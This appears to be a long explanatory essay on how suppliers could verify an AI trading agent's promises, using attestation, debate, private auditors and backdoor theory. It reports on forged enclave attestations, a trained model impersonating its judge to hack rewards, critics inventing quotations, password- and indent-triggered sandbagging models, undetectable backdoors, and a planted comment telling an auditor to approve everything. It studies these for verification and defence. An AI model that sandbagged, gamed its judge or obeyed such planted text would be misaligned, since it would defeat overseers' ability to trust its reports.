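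An attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because it does not have to cover the model's intermediate numbers. The chip runs the program normally and signs one short document. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's version, available since 2024, slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Sable and FlashProve take 41 to 94 times as much computation as running the model. The company can also keep its usual floating-point model, since nobody has to reproduce its rounding.

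In exchange, the growers have to assume that the isolation works and that nobody has extracted the signing key. Anyone who has the key can sign a false statement about any program.

### Tying an audit to the running agent

The cooperative's bookkeeper can't tell from a hash what the code does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so somebody has to examine the code that the hash identifies.

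The growers' auditor could read the pricing program, confirm that it rejects prices below 60 cents and sign a report that includes the program's hash. The growers' laptop would then accept an order only if the order's attestation contained the same hash. This would let the company keep its code secret from the growers. Allen and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor is a language model inside another enclave, but a human auditor would work equally well. *πCreds* (2026) proposes a similar credential, which a company could publish once and any customer could compare with any running copy.

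If the company changed the program, the growers would notice at the next order, even if no one told them that the auditor's report no longer applied. But a harmless security fix also changes the hash, so the auditor would have to approve every update quickly or hold up trade.

Auditors usually read source code, while the enclave hashes the machine code compiled from it. To confirm that the enclave runs the code they read, auditors can compile the source again and check that the hash matches, if the company's tools give identical results every time. *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that most users lack the skill to do this, but that a few experts could do it and publish the hashes for everyone else. *Attestable Audit* (2026) instead proposes compiling the source and running automated checks on it inside enclaves, so that nobody outside the company needs to see the code.

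Enclaves could also protect the growers' data in a way that auditors and proofs cannot. The growers could encrypt their harvest dates so that only an enclave running the approved program could decrypt them. If that program plans shipments and cannot export the data, the company never gets a copy to sell. Allen and colleagues describe the same arrangement for patients who contribute health records to train a medical model. The shipping plan would still reveal roughly when each orchard was ready, but not the growers' costs.

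The company could also try to erase its agent's record of a promise. Allen and colleagues warn that whoever operates an enclave can restart it from an earlier saved state, which erases everything since. An agent restarted from a February save would have no record of the price floor it promised in March, and its code would still have the right hash. Researchers have built systems in which enclaves on several machines keep track of one another's latest state, but these are difficult to set up correctly, and writing the 60-cent floor into the program itself would be simpler.

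### Proof-of-guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for developers who want to keep their agents' instructions private. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's messages and actions and blocks those that break a rule. The enclave first loads a public guardrail and then the developer's private agent. The measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent, and everything the agent reads, writes or does must pass through the guardrail. A user can therefore confirm, without seeing the agent, that the guardrail ran.

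Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud service. They tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and the user's check detected every change. Running in the enclave made tasks 25–38% slower, with a reported average of 34%. Signing an attestation took about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. That comes to about $1,700 a year, a small expense for a commodity trading company.

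They warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, so a flawless attestation would accompany a check that missed nearly half of them. A dishonest developer can also study a public guardrail and build an agent that gets past it. If the program around the guardrail has a flaw, the agent might switch the guardrail off from inside the enclave.

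The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, also ran outside the attested system. The agent queried it over the internet, so the attestation covered how the agent asked but not which weights produced the reply. In the version that ran as a Telegram chatbot, the attestation covered the agent's answer but not the user's question. An attested "Yes, we agree" could therefore be the answer to a different offer, so the growers should insist that every attested order repeat all the terms.

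This design works much better for a price floor than for a ban on unsafe messages, because an agent can't use persuasive wording to change the result of comparing a price with 60.

### Forged attestations

In autumn 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks on enclaves that needed little more than cheap equipment and physical access to the server. The Hacker News reported that Battering RAM broke Intel's and AMD's protections with a $50 device. WireTap went further and forged attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose employer builds on enclaves, reports that the attack took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment, and that Intel's verification software accepted the forgeries.

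WireTap worked only on older servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did the same to current ones, again with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They forged Intel attestations that counted as fully up to date, and they passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no protection.

An auditor who is sometimes fooled still catches some cheats, but a company that has extracted a signing key can cheat and still pass every attestation check that relies on the key, until somebody revokes it. If the trading company kept the server in its own office, $1,000 would be a small price for access to the growers' data.

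The chip makers did not treat this as a flaw to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel says an update cannot fix processors already in use.

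Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Allen and colleagues think the makers never designed them for that. The makers gave up some physical protection in the server versions to cover far more memory, and they built those versions to stop hostile software. That may be enough for a hospital that rents a machine in a well-run data centre, but it should not satisfy the growers if the company they are checking owns the machine.

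In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented another low-cost device that can be installed in minutes and that also let the researchers forge Intel attestations.

### Guarded buildings

The most practical reply is to put the server where the company cannot touch it. The essay on physical integrity describes the armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. A trading company that rented a machine there would have to bribe or deceive the staff before it could attach anything to it. The cloud provider has no stake in the price of apples, and it could lose a very large business if it helped the company tamper with the machine.

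But an ordinary Intel attestation does not show where the chip is. Someone could run Google's published start-up software in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Customers therefore also need a signature from whoever has custody of the machine, which Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations already include. (Amazon's system, which Jin and colleagues used, does not encrypt memory and relies entirely on trust in Amazon.) *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Intel draft from July, sets out a standard format for linking an owner, such as a cloud provider, to a particular chip. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends witnesses to confirm who controls the hardware, which is reliable but slow.

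Blockchain networks were the most exposed, because many of them let anyone with a valid attestation join. Chuang and colleagues report that several are now adding location checks or lists of approved chips. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had some control over who could join or added one. The growers shouldn't rely on an attestation alone either. They could require in the contract that the agent run at a named cloud provider and that the provider sign each attestation.

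Guards don't help if the cloud provider is dishonest or the attack needs only software. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack that would let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD attestations. The same research project then published XCA's *Mior* (2026), another such attack with similar results. Hardware makers can often fix these flaws with updates, so the growers' laptop has to check versions, but this check cannot detect flaws nobody has found.

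A genuine attestation can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a customer verified a real enclave but sent encrypted data to a compromised computer. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In such a case, the price floor would still hold if each attestation covered the whole order, but the harvest data might be exposed, and the growers could not get it back.

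### When neither side trusts the other's chips

Two rival governments would have a harder time than the growers. If the United States and China wanted to check each other's use of AI, neither could safely rely on a data centre in the other's territory. American agencies issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the essay on physical integrity. These letters demand records and usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Using a data centre in a third country would not solve the problem, because both governments would still have to trust the chip maker. Allen and colleagues write that nothing in the design of attestation would stop a chip maker and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave.

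Inspecting the chips would not establish that they can be trusted either. Researchers have shown how to alter a chip during manufacture in ways that ordinary optical inspection misses. In decades of arms control talks, American and Russian negotiators did not agree on a chip that both sides trusted, though they did allow inspectors outside each other's missile factories.

Rivals could borrow that approach and supervise a data centre together, with each side trusting only its own computers. All traffic would leave the building through optical fibre, and a splitter with no electronics would send a copy to the inspecting side's machine. That machine would hash each output and send the inspectors only the hash, a serial number and a signature. The data centre's owner could check that these messages contained no secrets.

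The inspectors would later choose some outputs at random. For each one, the owner would bring the prompt and the weights into a sealed room, where both sides' computers would repeat the calculation and compare the hash. Only a verdict would leave the room. If a share *q* of the outputs broke the agreement, the chance that *n* random checks would all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *q* is 3/*n*. So 300 checks with no violations would give the inspectors 95% confidence that less than 1% of the outputs broke the agreement, however large the data centre.

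This is still a proposal, and much of the engineering is unfinished. The repeated calculation has to match the original exactly, which ordinary AI hardware does not guarantee. Training is harder to check than answering prompts, because thousands of chips exchange results continuously and inspectors cannot easily repeat one part alone. The scheme covers only the buildings the inspectors know about, so a treaty would also need a reliable count of AI chips. That may be feasible, since only a handful of factories make the most advanced ones.

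## The case for AI models that verify other AI models

An attestation identifies the program that is running, but somebody still has to read that program. A small cooperative can hardly afford to hire a human auditor after every update. Supporters of verifier models want a second AI model to do the reading, since it can review a company's code in about an hour and repeat the review the next day.

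The optimists start from the premise that an answer is easier to check than to find. A person might need days to find the one payment in 50,000 that cheated a grower, but once somebody points to it, the bookkeeper can confirm in a minute that it was 5 cents short. A strong model could do the search and leave people to confirm the result, but it might also withhold what it found. The optimists would therefore use two strong models with opposing goals, one to defend the trading agent and one to attack it. The growers would only need to recognise a lie after one of the models had exposed it.

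### How a weak judge can learn from strong machines

Suppose the bookkeeper is colour-blind, and a machine claims that two otherwise identical apples have different colours. The bookkeeper hides the apples, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the machine whether they have changed places. The machine can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the bookkeeper can be almost certain that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

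Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof, and the sumcheck protocol is another example. Both work with a single untrusted machine, but only for claims with the right mathematical structure. A second machine that disagrees with the first makes it possible to check almost any computation.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, built a system in which a client gives the same job to several servers and always learns the correct answer if at least one of them is honest. A majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

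Suppose two servers each take a million steps to calculate what the company owes the growers, and they report different totals. They started from the same data, so there must be a first step at which their results diverged. To find it, the growers' laptop requests a hash of each server's work at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the servers diverged later, and if not, earlier. Repeating this halving about twenty times narrows the million steps down to one, which the laptop then runs itself to see which server got it wrong. This method is called refereed delegation, with the laptop as the referee.

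*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. The referee finds the training step where two providers' results diverged, then the single operation within that step. Repeating this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The providers have to get identical results on different hardware, so the researchers wrote software that fixes the order of additions, which slowed a small Llama model by around 60%. Because two providers do the same work, the method needs at least twice the computation of running the model once, but the researchers estimated the total at less than ten times. In early 2025 they estimated that cryptographic proofs needed 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. Sable and FlashProve have since brought that below 100 times, so refereed delegation has lost much of its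 advantage.

It would also suit the growers less than a proof would. The second provider needs the model's weights, which the trading company may not be allowed to share. If both providers return the same false answer, no dispute arises and the laptop accepts it. Even an honest result would confirm only which computation took place.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) used two competing experts to help a customer learn which of two models makes fewer errors, when finding the truth in even one case requires an expensive experiment. In the simplest version, the customer sends both experts a random sample of cases, and they report what each model predicts and what the truth is. If they disagree anywhere, the customer checks one disputed value and relies on the expert who was right about it. In the more precise version, a single check of the truth is enough to choose a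 model whose error rate is at most slightly above the better one's. With only one expert, the customer would have to check the truth in almost every case.

This would let the growers compare two trading agents with little effort, provided that one expert is honest. But the result is about average performance on a chosen range of cases, so an agent that behaves slightly better in ordinary years could win the comparison and still abandon the growers when the market collapses.

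### How a debate exposes a lie

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, each attacking the weakest point in the other's case, until their disagreement is about something simple enough for a person to judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge of a debate has to read. In their version, one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step of a computation. The other, Bob, accepts the results or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs. For a computation of about a billion steps, the location takes 30 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 33 bits in total. They proved that for every problem an efficient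 debate can decide, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Some of these problems could take ordinary computers an astronomically long time.

The theorem assumes that Bob can find the faulty step. Suppose Alice defends the claim "our system cannot export the harvest data" with an argument of 10,000 steps, one of which is faulty. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong, because the data is already on sale, but still be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it cast doubt on debate for several years after Beth Barnes described it in 2020.

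*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a way around this problem. Bob gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob could give each of the 10,000 steps a probability of 99.99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so he can doubt the conclusion without knowing where the error is. But no human judge can tell 99.99% from 100%, so the method works well only for arguments that survive small errors in their parts. If an argument is too fragile, an honest Alice may fail to establish a true claim, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one.

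The newest result, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), presents a protocol that penalizes fragile arguments. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob either disputes one part or shows that a small error would overturn the whole argument, in which case Alice loses. The paper's example is about research papers, but supplier records work just as well. Suppose Alice claims that the trading company treated most of its 99 past suppliers fairly, and names 66 who she says were satisfied. If the claim is false, at most 49 suppliers were satisfied, so at least 17 of the 66 names are lies. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a lie if he checks one name at random, and only about a 4% chance of missing every lie if he checks ten different names. If Alice had named just 50 satisfied suppliers, a single lie could change the majority, and Bob would have to check all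 50.

Each disputed part may need an argument of its own. With three levels of such arguments, Bob's chance of reaching a lie in one run is about 1 in 64, so he would need about 190 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Going through every branch would mean checking nearly a million items. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does, while the 2025 method guaranteed this only on average. They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better without more information about how people reach their judgments.

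The promises to the growers are fragile, in that a single violation makes them false. Checking a sample of orders therefore can't establish that "the agent never paid less than 60 cents", but ordinary software can compare every payment with that minimum. "Nothing in the system ever passes on the harvest data" is harder to verify, because there is no complete list of places to look. An opposing model that finds a leak can point to it, but if it finds none, the growers can't conclude much.

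### What happened when people and models judged debates

Experiments on debate up to 2024 had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but it tended to help much less when the judge had the same information.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. Groups that combined their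 answers in a weighted vote did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are real, but the judges would still be weak checks on agents. If a judge who is right 57.6% of the time makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the judge passes 57.6% of honest agents and 42.4% of dishonest ones. By the earlier formula, an agent would then profit from breaking any promise whose cost to keep was more than about 26% of what the deal was worth to it. The group vote would raise that limit to about 47%. Science questions are not commercial promises, though, and the growers know more about apples than the judges knew about their topics.

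Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but chance could explain that drop. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve group accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had a strong model solve programming or logic problems, a copy of it criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the criticism led the judge to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than when it heard only the solver's defence, while rejecting almost no additional correct ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge summarised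 the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a verifier, the growers could test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks the criticism. They could also use a single critique, since one achieved almost the whole gain and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Training is a harder test of a judge, because the model being trained can learn to exploit what the judge overlooks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a reward that depended on whether a weaker Gemini model judged its answers correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.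 Its reward kept rising even though its answers became less accurate.

The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers against the correct ones. Accuracy with a critic did not collapse after the peak, which matters more than the modest difference in the peaks.

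Without a word limit, critics won almost every case by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, although this left less room to explain subtle errors. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it earned its reward only when the judge rejected them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

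In prover-verifier training, a related method, a strong model learns to write solutions that a small model can check. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the strong model can also learn to exploit the small one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges of mathematics answers, working from instructions alone, are easy to exploit through training. The answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, so they would not have looked like attacks.

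The trading company could do the same with any verifier it had a copy of, training its agent on the verifier's verdicts until the agent passed, perhaps without anyone intending to cheat. The growers should therefore choose their own verifier, avoid announcing which one it is and change it from time to time.

### Verifiers that read secrets

A model that examines the trading company's files will see information the company wants to keep from its suppliers, and even an honest debate could reveal some of it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that a debater usually has several ways to win with accurate arguments and can choose among them so that the transcript also carries information about something else. Each round may leak only a tiny amount, but this can add up steadily over many rounds without affecting the verdict. The researchers suggest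 checking for persistent small deviations, which limits this kind of leak but does not rule out others.

A simpler protection is to strictly limit what the verifier can output. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as the trusted third party between people who will not show each other their data. Two people who want to know which of them is richer could give their figures to a model that can answer only "first" or "second". The model must be capable enough to answer correctly and must keep no memory of what it has read, and both sides must be able to verify which model, prompt and limits are in use. Cryptography can already solve this problem, but it can't practically decide whether a set of emails shows bad faith. In exchange for using a model, people give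 up mathematical certainty, because nobody can prove that it will always interpret a vague question as they meant it.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built an auditor of this kind for private code. With the growers and the trading company in the two roles, it would work like this:

1. The company hashes every file and signs the list. It also sets limits, for example 40 questions and 50 requests for files per question.
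2. An AI auditor starts inside an enclave. Its own code is public, and an attestation shows both sides that this code is running.
3. The growers' AI agent breaks a broad question, such as "Does every order respect the price floor?", into narrow ones.
4. The auditor lists, searches and reads the company's files. It can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else.
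5. The company and the auditor each sign a running hash of every file request and reply. The growers receive a signed certificate for each answer. The auditor's reasons go to the company in encrypted form, and the company can produce them in a dispute.

A choice among four answers carries at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a program or a 256-bit key, but plenty for a short secret. If the company's highest acceptable price is below €1.28 a kilo, seven yes-or-no questions can find it to the cent. Rowstron suggests that the company could also approve each question beforehand, which would prevent this but would let it refuse awkward questions.

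Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 questions. The system answered "yes" for 18 papers when asked whether the code implemented the paper, "partial" for two and "no" for one. In 19 cases, it found good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. A person checked the unexpected answers, and they seemed correct. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a wrong paper, the system answered "no" to both questions every time.

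When Rowstron tested the system on its own code, it detected that the program lacked the limit on questions described in a draft. This is a better sign than catching a fraud as easy to spot as an unrelated paper.

The system did worse on matters of judgment. Three of the five questions, about completeness, quality and cryptography, did not depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. In one project, the system judged the code complete enough to compile, but a coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons. The growers should therefore ask whether any order can bypass the price check rather than whether the software is "good".

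The test lacked two important parts of the design. Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave, so the experiments simulated one. The language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers and received whatever the auditor read. A company could also plant a comment in its code telling the auditor to approve everything. The signed record would preserve evidence of this, but it would help in court only if somebody became suspicious.

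A related design, the auditor in a box, has an open-source prototype that runs in a real enclave. The two sides first write and sign a plan that fixes the data, questions, model and form of the answer. The enclave carries out only that plan. If the model wrongly reports a violation, the accused side can submit further evidence or propose a new question, which the model evaluates inside the enclave. A public log records successful and rejected appeals, so repeated attempts to get a better verdict are visible.

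The designers argue that appeals make it safe to set the auditor to be suspicious, because the accused can correct false alarms. A suspicious auditor would help the growers by lowering the false-pass rate. But a company that wrongly passes has no reason to appeal, so appeals never correct the errors that would hurt the growers most. Both sides also know which open model is in the box, so the company could refine a hidden instruction on its own copy until it worked.

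Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version that allows longer answers. They found that an enclave alone is not enough, because a cleverly worded question can make the model inside repeat what it has read. They trained the model to resist such questions, then added a second model that checks each answer and a step that rewrites any answer that reveals too much. Leaks became very rare, and the models lost less than 6 percentage points on general tests. The hardware signs a record of which model ran, what it received and what it answered. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are far weaker at reading code than the model Rowstron used.

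### What the growers could ask

An automated auditing agent is an AI model that tests behaviour, whereas the verifiers above read files or judge arguments. It invents situations, plays the other people in them, reads the replies and follows up anything suspicious. For the growers, it could pose as a head office that demands savings while the market stands at 45 cents, or as a rival buyer who offers money for harvest dates. It could run thousands of variations in the time a human tester takes to write a few.

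When such an agent finds a broken promise, it produces a transcript that anyone can read, and somebody else can run the same situation again. When it finds nothing, the growers learn only that this particular search failed. The same difference runs through the other questions they might ask:

| Question to the verifier | Evidence if the answer is bad | Who could judge that evidence |
|---|---|---|
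| Did the company ever pay a contracted grower less than 60 cents? | One payment | The bookkeeper, with a bank statement |
| Can an order reach a supplier without passing the price check? | A route through the code | A programmer, in an hour or so |
| Can any program besides the shipping planner read the harvest data? | A permission or a copied file | A programmer with access to the system |
| Does the agent offer the data for sale when a buyer tempts it? | A transcript | Anyone, if the situation was realistic |
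| Will the agent still keep its promise in the fourth year? | An opinion | Nobody |

The growers can check nearly every problem the verifier reports, but they can hardly ever check its assurance that a problem doesn't exist. If it answers that no order can bypass the price check, a programmer would have to repeat the whole search to be sure. A formal proof would be better here, and the growers could ask the verifier to write one for Lean to check. No such proof exists for the question about the fourth year, and having a second model argue the opposite would only give the growers two conflicting opinions.

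The growers can measure how reliable a verifier model's approval is, which they can't easily do with a human auditor's. Their programmer could take a sample trading program, make 32 copies and hide a different fault in each, such as an order route that skips the price check or a job that emails the harvest file to the sales department. The programmer would mix these with sound copies, so that a verifier that rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score. If the verifier catches all 32 faults, the growers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. They need roughly this level of confidence for a promise that costs the company 90% of the contract's value. Repeating the test whenever they changed verifiers would take little more than the programmer's time. The test wouldn't show whether the verifier catches tricks the programmer had not thought of,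 and a company that wanted to sell the data would look for one of those.

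## Does a check on the program show that the promise will be kept?

Proofs, hardware and verifier models can at best show the growers which agent they are dealing with and what it ran in the past. The growers still have to predict what it will do when the market falls to 45 cents, perhaps in the fourth year and after a dozen updates.

Whether a check on the program shows that the promise will be kept depends largely on whether keeping it relies on the neural network or on the ordinary code around it. Supporters of technical checks think the hard part is over once the program has been checked, because its behaviour follows from its code and inputs. They are right about much of the ordinary code. Sceptics answer that someone can have the complete program and still be unable to find out what it will do, which is mostly true of the neural network.

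### What Rice's theorem rules out

The oldest reason for scepticism is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as "never offers less than 60 cents", unless all programs have that property or none do.

No procedure can always recognise whether a trading program will break a price floor. Take any program P and build a trading program that runs P until it finishes and then offers 55 cents, which is below the floor. The trading program breaks the floor only if P finishes. A procedure that could always recognise floor-breaking programs could therefore determine, for every P, whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

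The theorem rules out only a procedure that handles every program and never answers "don't know". It still allows proofs about a particular program, such as the payment program with its 60-cent limit, and the growers can refuse to deal with any program that comes without such a proof. Some harmless programs will fail that rule, but a company that wants the fruit can write one that passes.

Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle to checking a neural network either. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive about 10^5,000 different texts. That number is finite, so someone with unlimited time could calculate the model's response to every text. Nobody has that much time, so the practical question is whether a cleverer search could find the dangerous texts without trying them all.

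### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

Sometimes no such search exists. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key guarantee approval by changing an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

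"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that is activated with a secret key to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Someone without the key who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For certain simple kinds of network, the paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data.

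Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). If those assumptions hold, the limit applies to people and to every efficient algorithm, including a verifier model or another company's trading agent. Even an agent that was very good at reading weights could not find such a backdoor unless it could also break the cryptography.

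A trading model could ignore the price floor whenever the decimals in a market report form a secret pattern. Proofs and attestations would correctly confirm that the examined model was the one running, and auditors could test it for years without hitting the pattern.

But the version of the theorem in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the weights covers networks far simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The theorem also requires somebody to plant the backdoor on purpose. A large AI developer has no obvious reason to plant one against apple growers, and a trading company that rents its model can't plant one.

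The most common way of planting backdoors does not hide them this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker who influences a model only by adding training examples in which a secret pattern leads to a bad response. Because this training learns the pattern from examples, a defender with the weights and equally many examples, each labelled as triggering or harmless, can learn it by repeating the training. If the attacker chooses a pattern too hard to learn this way, the attacker's own training fails too.

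Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result would not help the growers much, because the defender needs examples that trigger the bad behaviour, and the growers' first example might well be the broken promise. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

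Goldwasser and colleagues considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the trainer followed a fixed procedure, but this suits only customers who know how to train the model and are just renting computers. Adding random noise to each input can also work if the customer knows roughly how large the secret changes that trigger the backdoor are, but a dishonest trainer who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that still works.

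### Experiments on finding hidden aims

People can hide a model's aim from today's auditors without a secret key. Researchers have trained models to conceal something and then challenged other people to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which four teams examined a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in its training system's scoring to get high scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this hidden aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only an ordinary user's access.

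The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a harder game with outside partners, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately did badly on tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless a meaningless password came before its instructions. The other, Oak, failed hacking exercises when its list of tools had the usual four-space indent, but did well when the indent was two spaces. Two of the other three models had harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, that the first team had added to attract suspicion.

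The searchers first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly and declared only Cedar fit for use. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Cedar's scores jumped after a single example, which exposed its sandbagging, and the searchers ended with two correct verdicts out of five. Later analysis showed that one correct example would have brought out Oak's full ability too. But the same training also improved some honest models, so a jump in scores did not prove sandbagging.

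In those final verdicts, the searchers cleared one of the two sandbaggers and one of the three honest models. Five models are far too few to estimate a false-pass rate, but a check that clears a larger share of cheats than of honest agents gives nobody a reason to be honest. The first team trained its models specifically to deceive, so the game is closer to a case of a malicious developer than to one of an accidental fault.

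The method that worked best, training on a correct answer, would not work for promises. It reveals knowledge that the model already has, but training the trading agent on examples of kept promises would change its disposition instead of revealing it, and the trading company could go on running the original agent.

AuditBench used an AI agent as the investigator, which made many more trials possible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They then trained the versions not to confess. In each run, the investigator, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right.

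With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue. Access to the target's internal activity helped less. One technique that pushed targets towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because they admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued those.

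How a model had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and received the milder training against confessing. The average was 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stricter training, and on these models nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

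One of the hidden behaviours is close to the growers' worry. The model only praised Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed this behaviour. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 out of 16 runs on the versions with the milder training.

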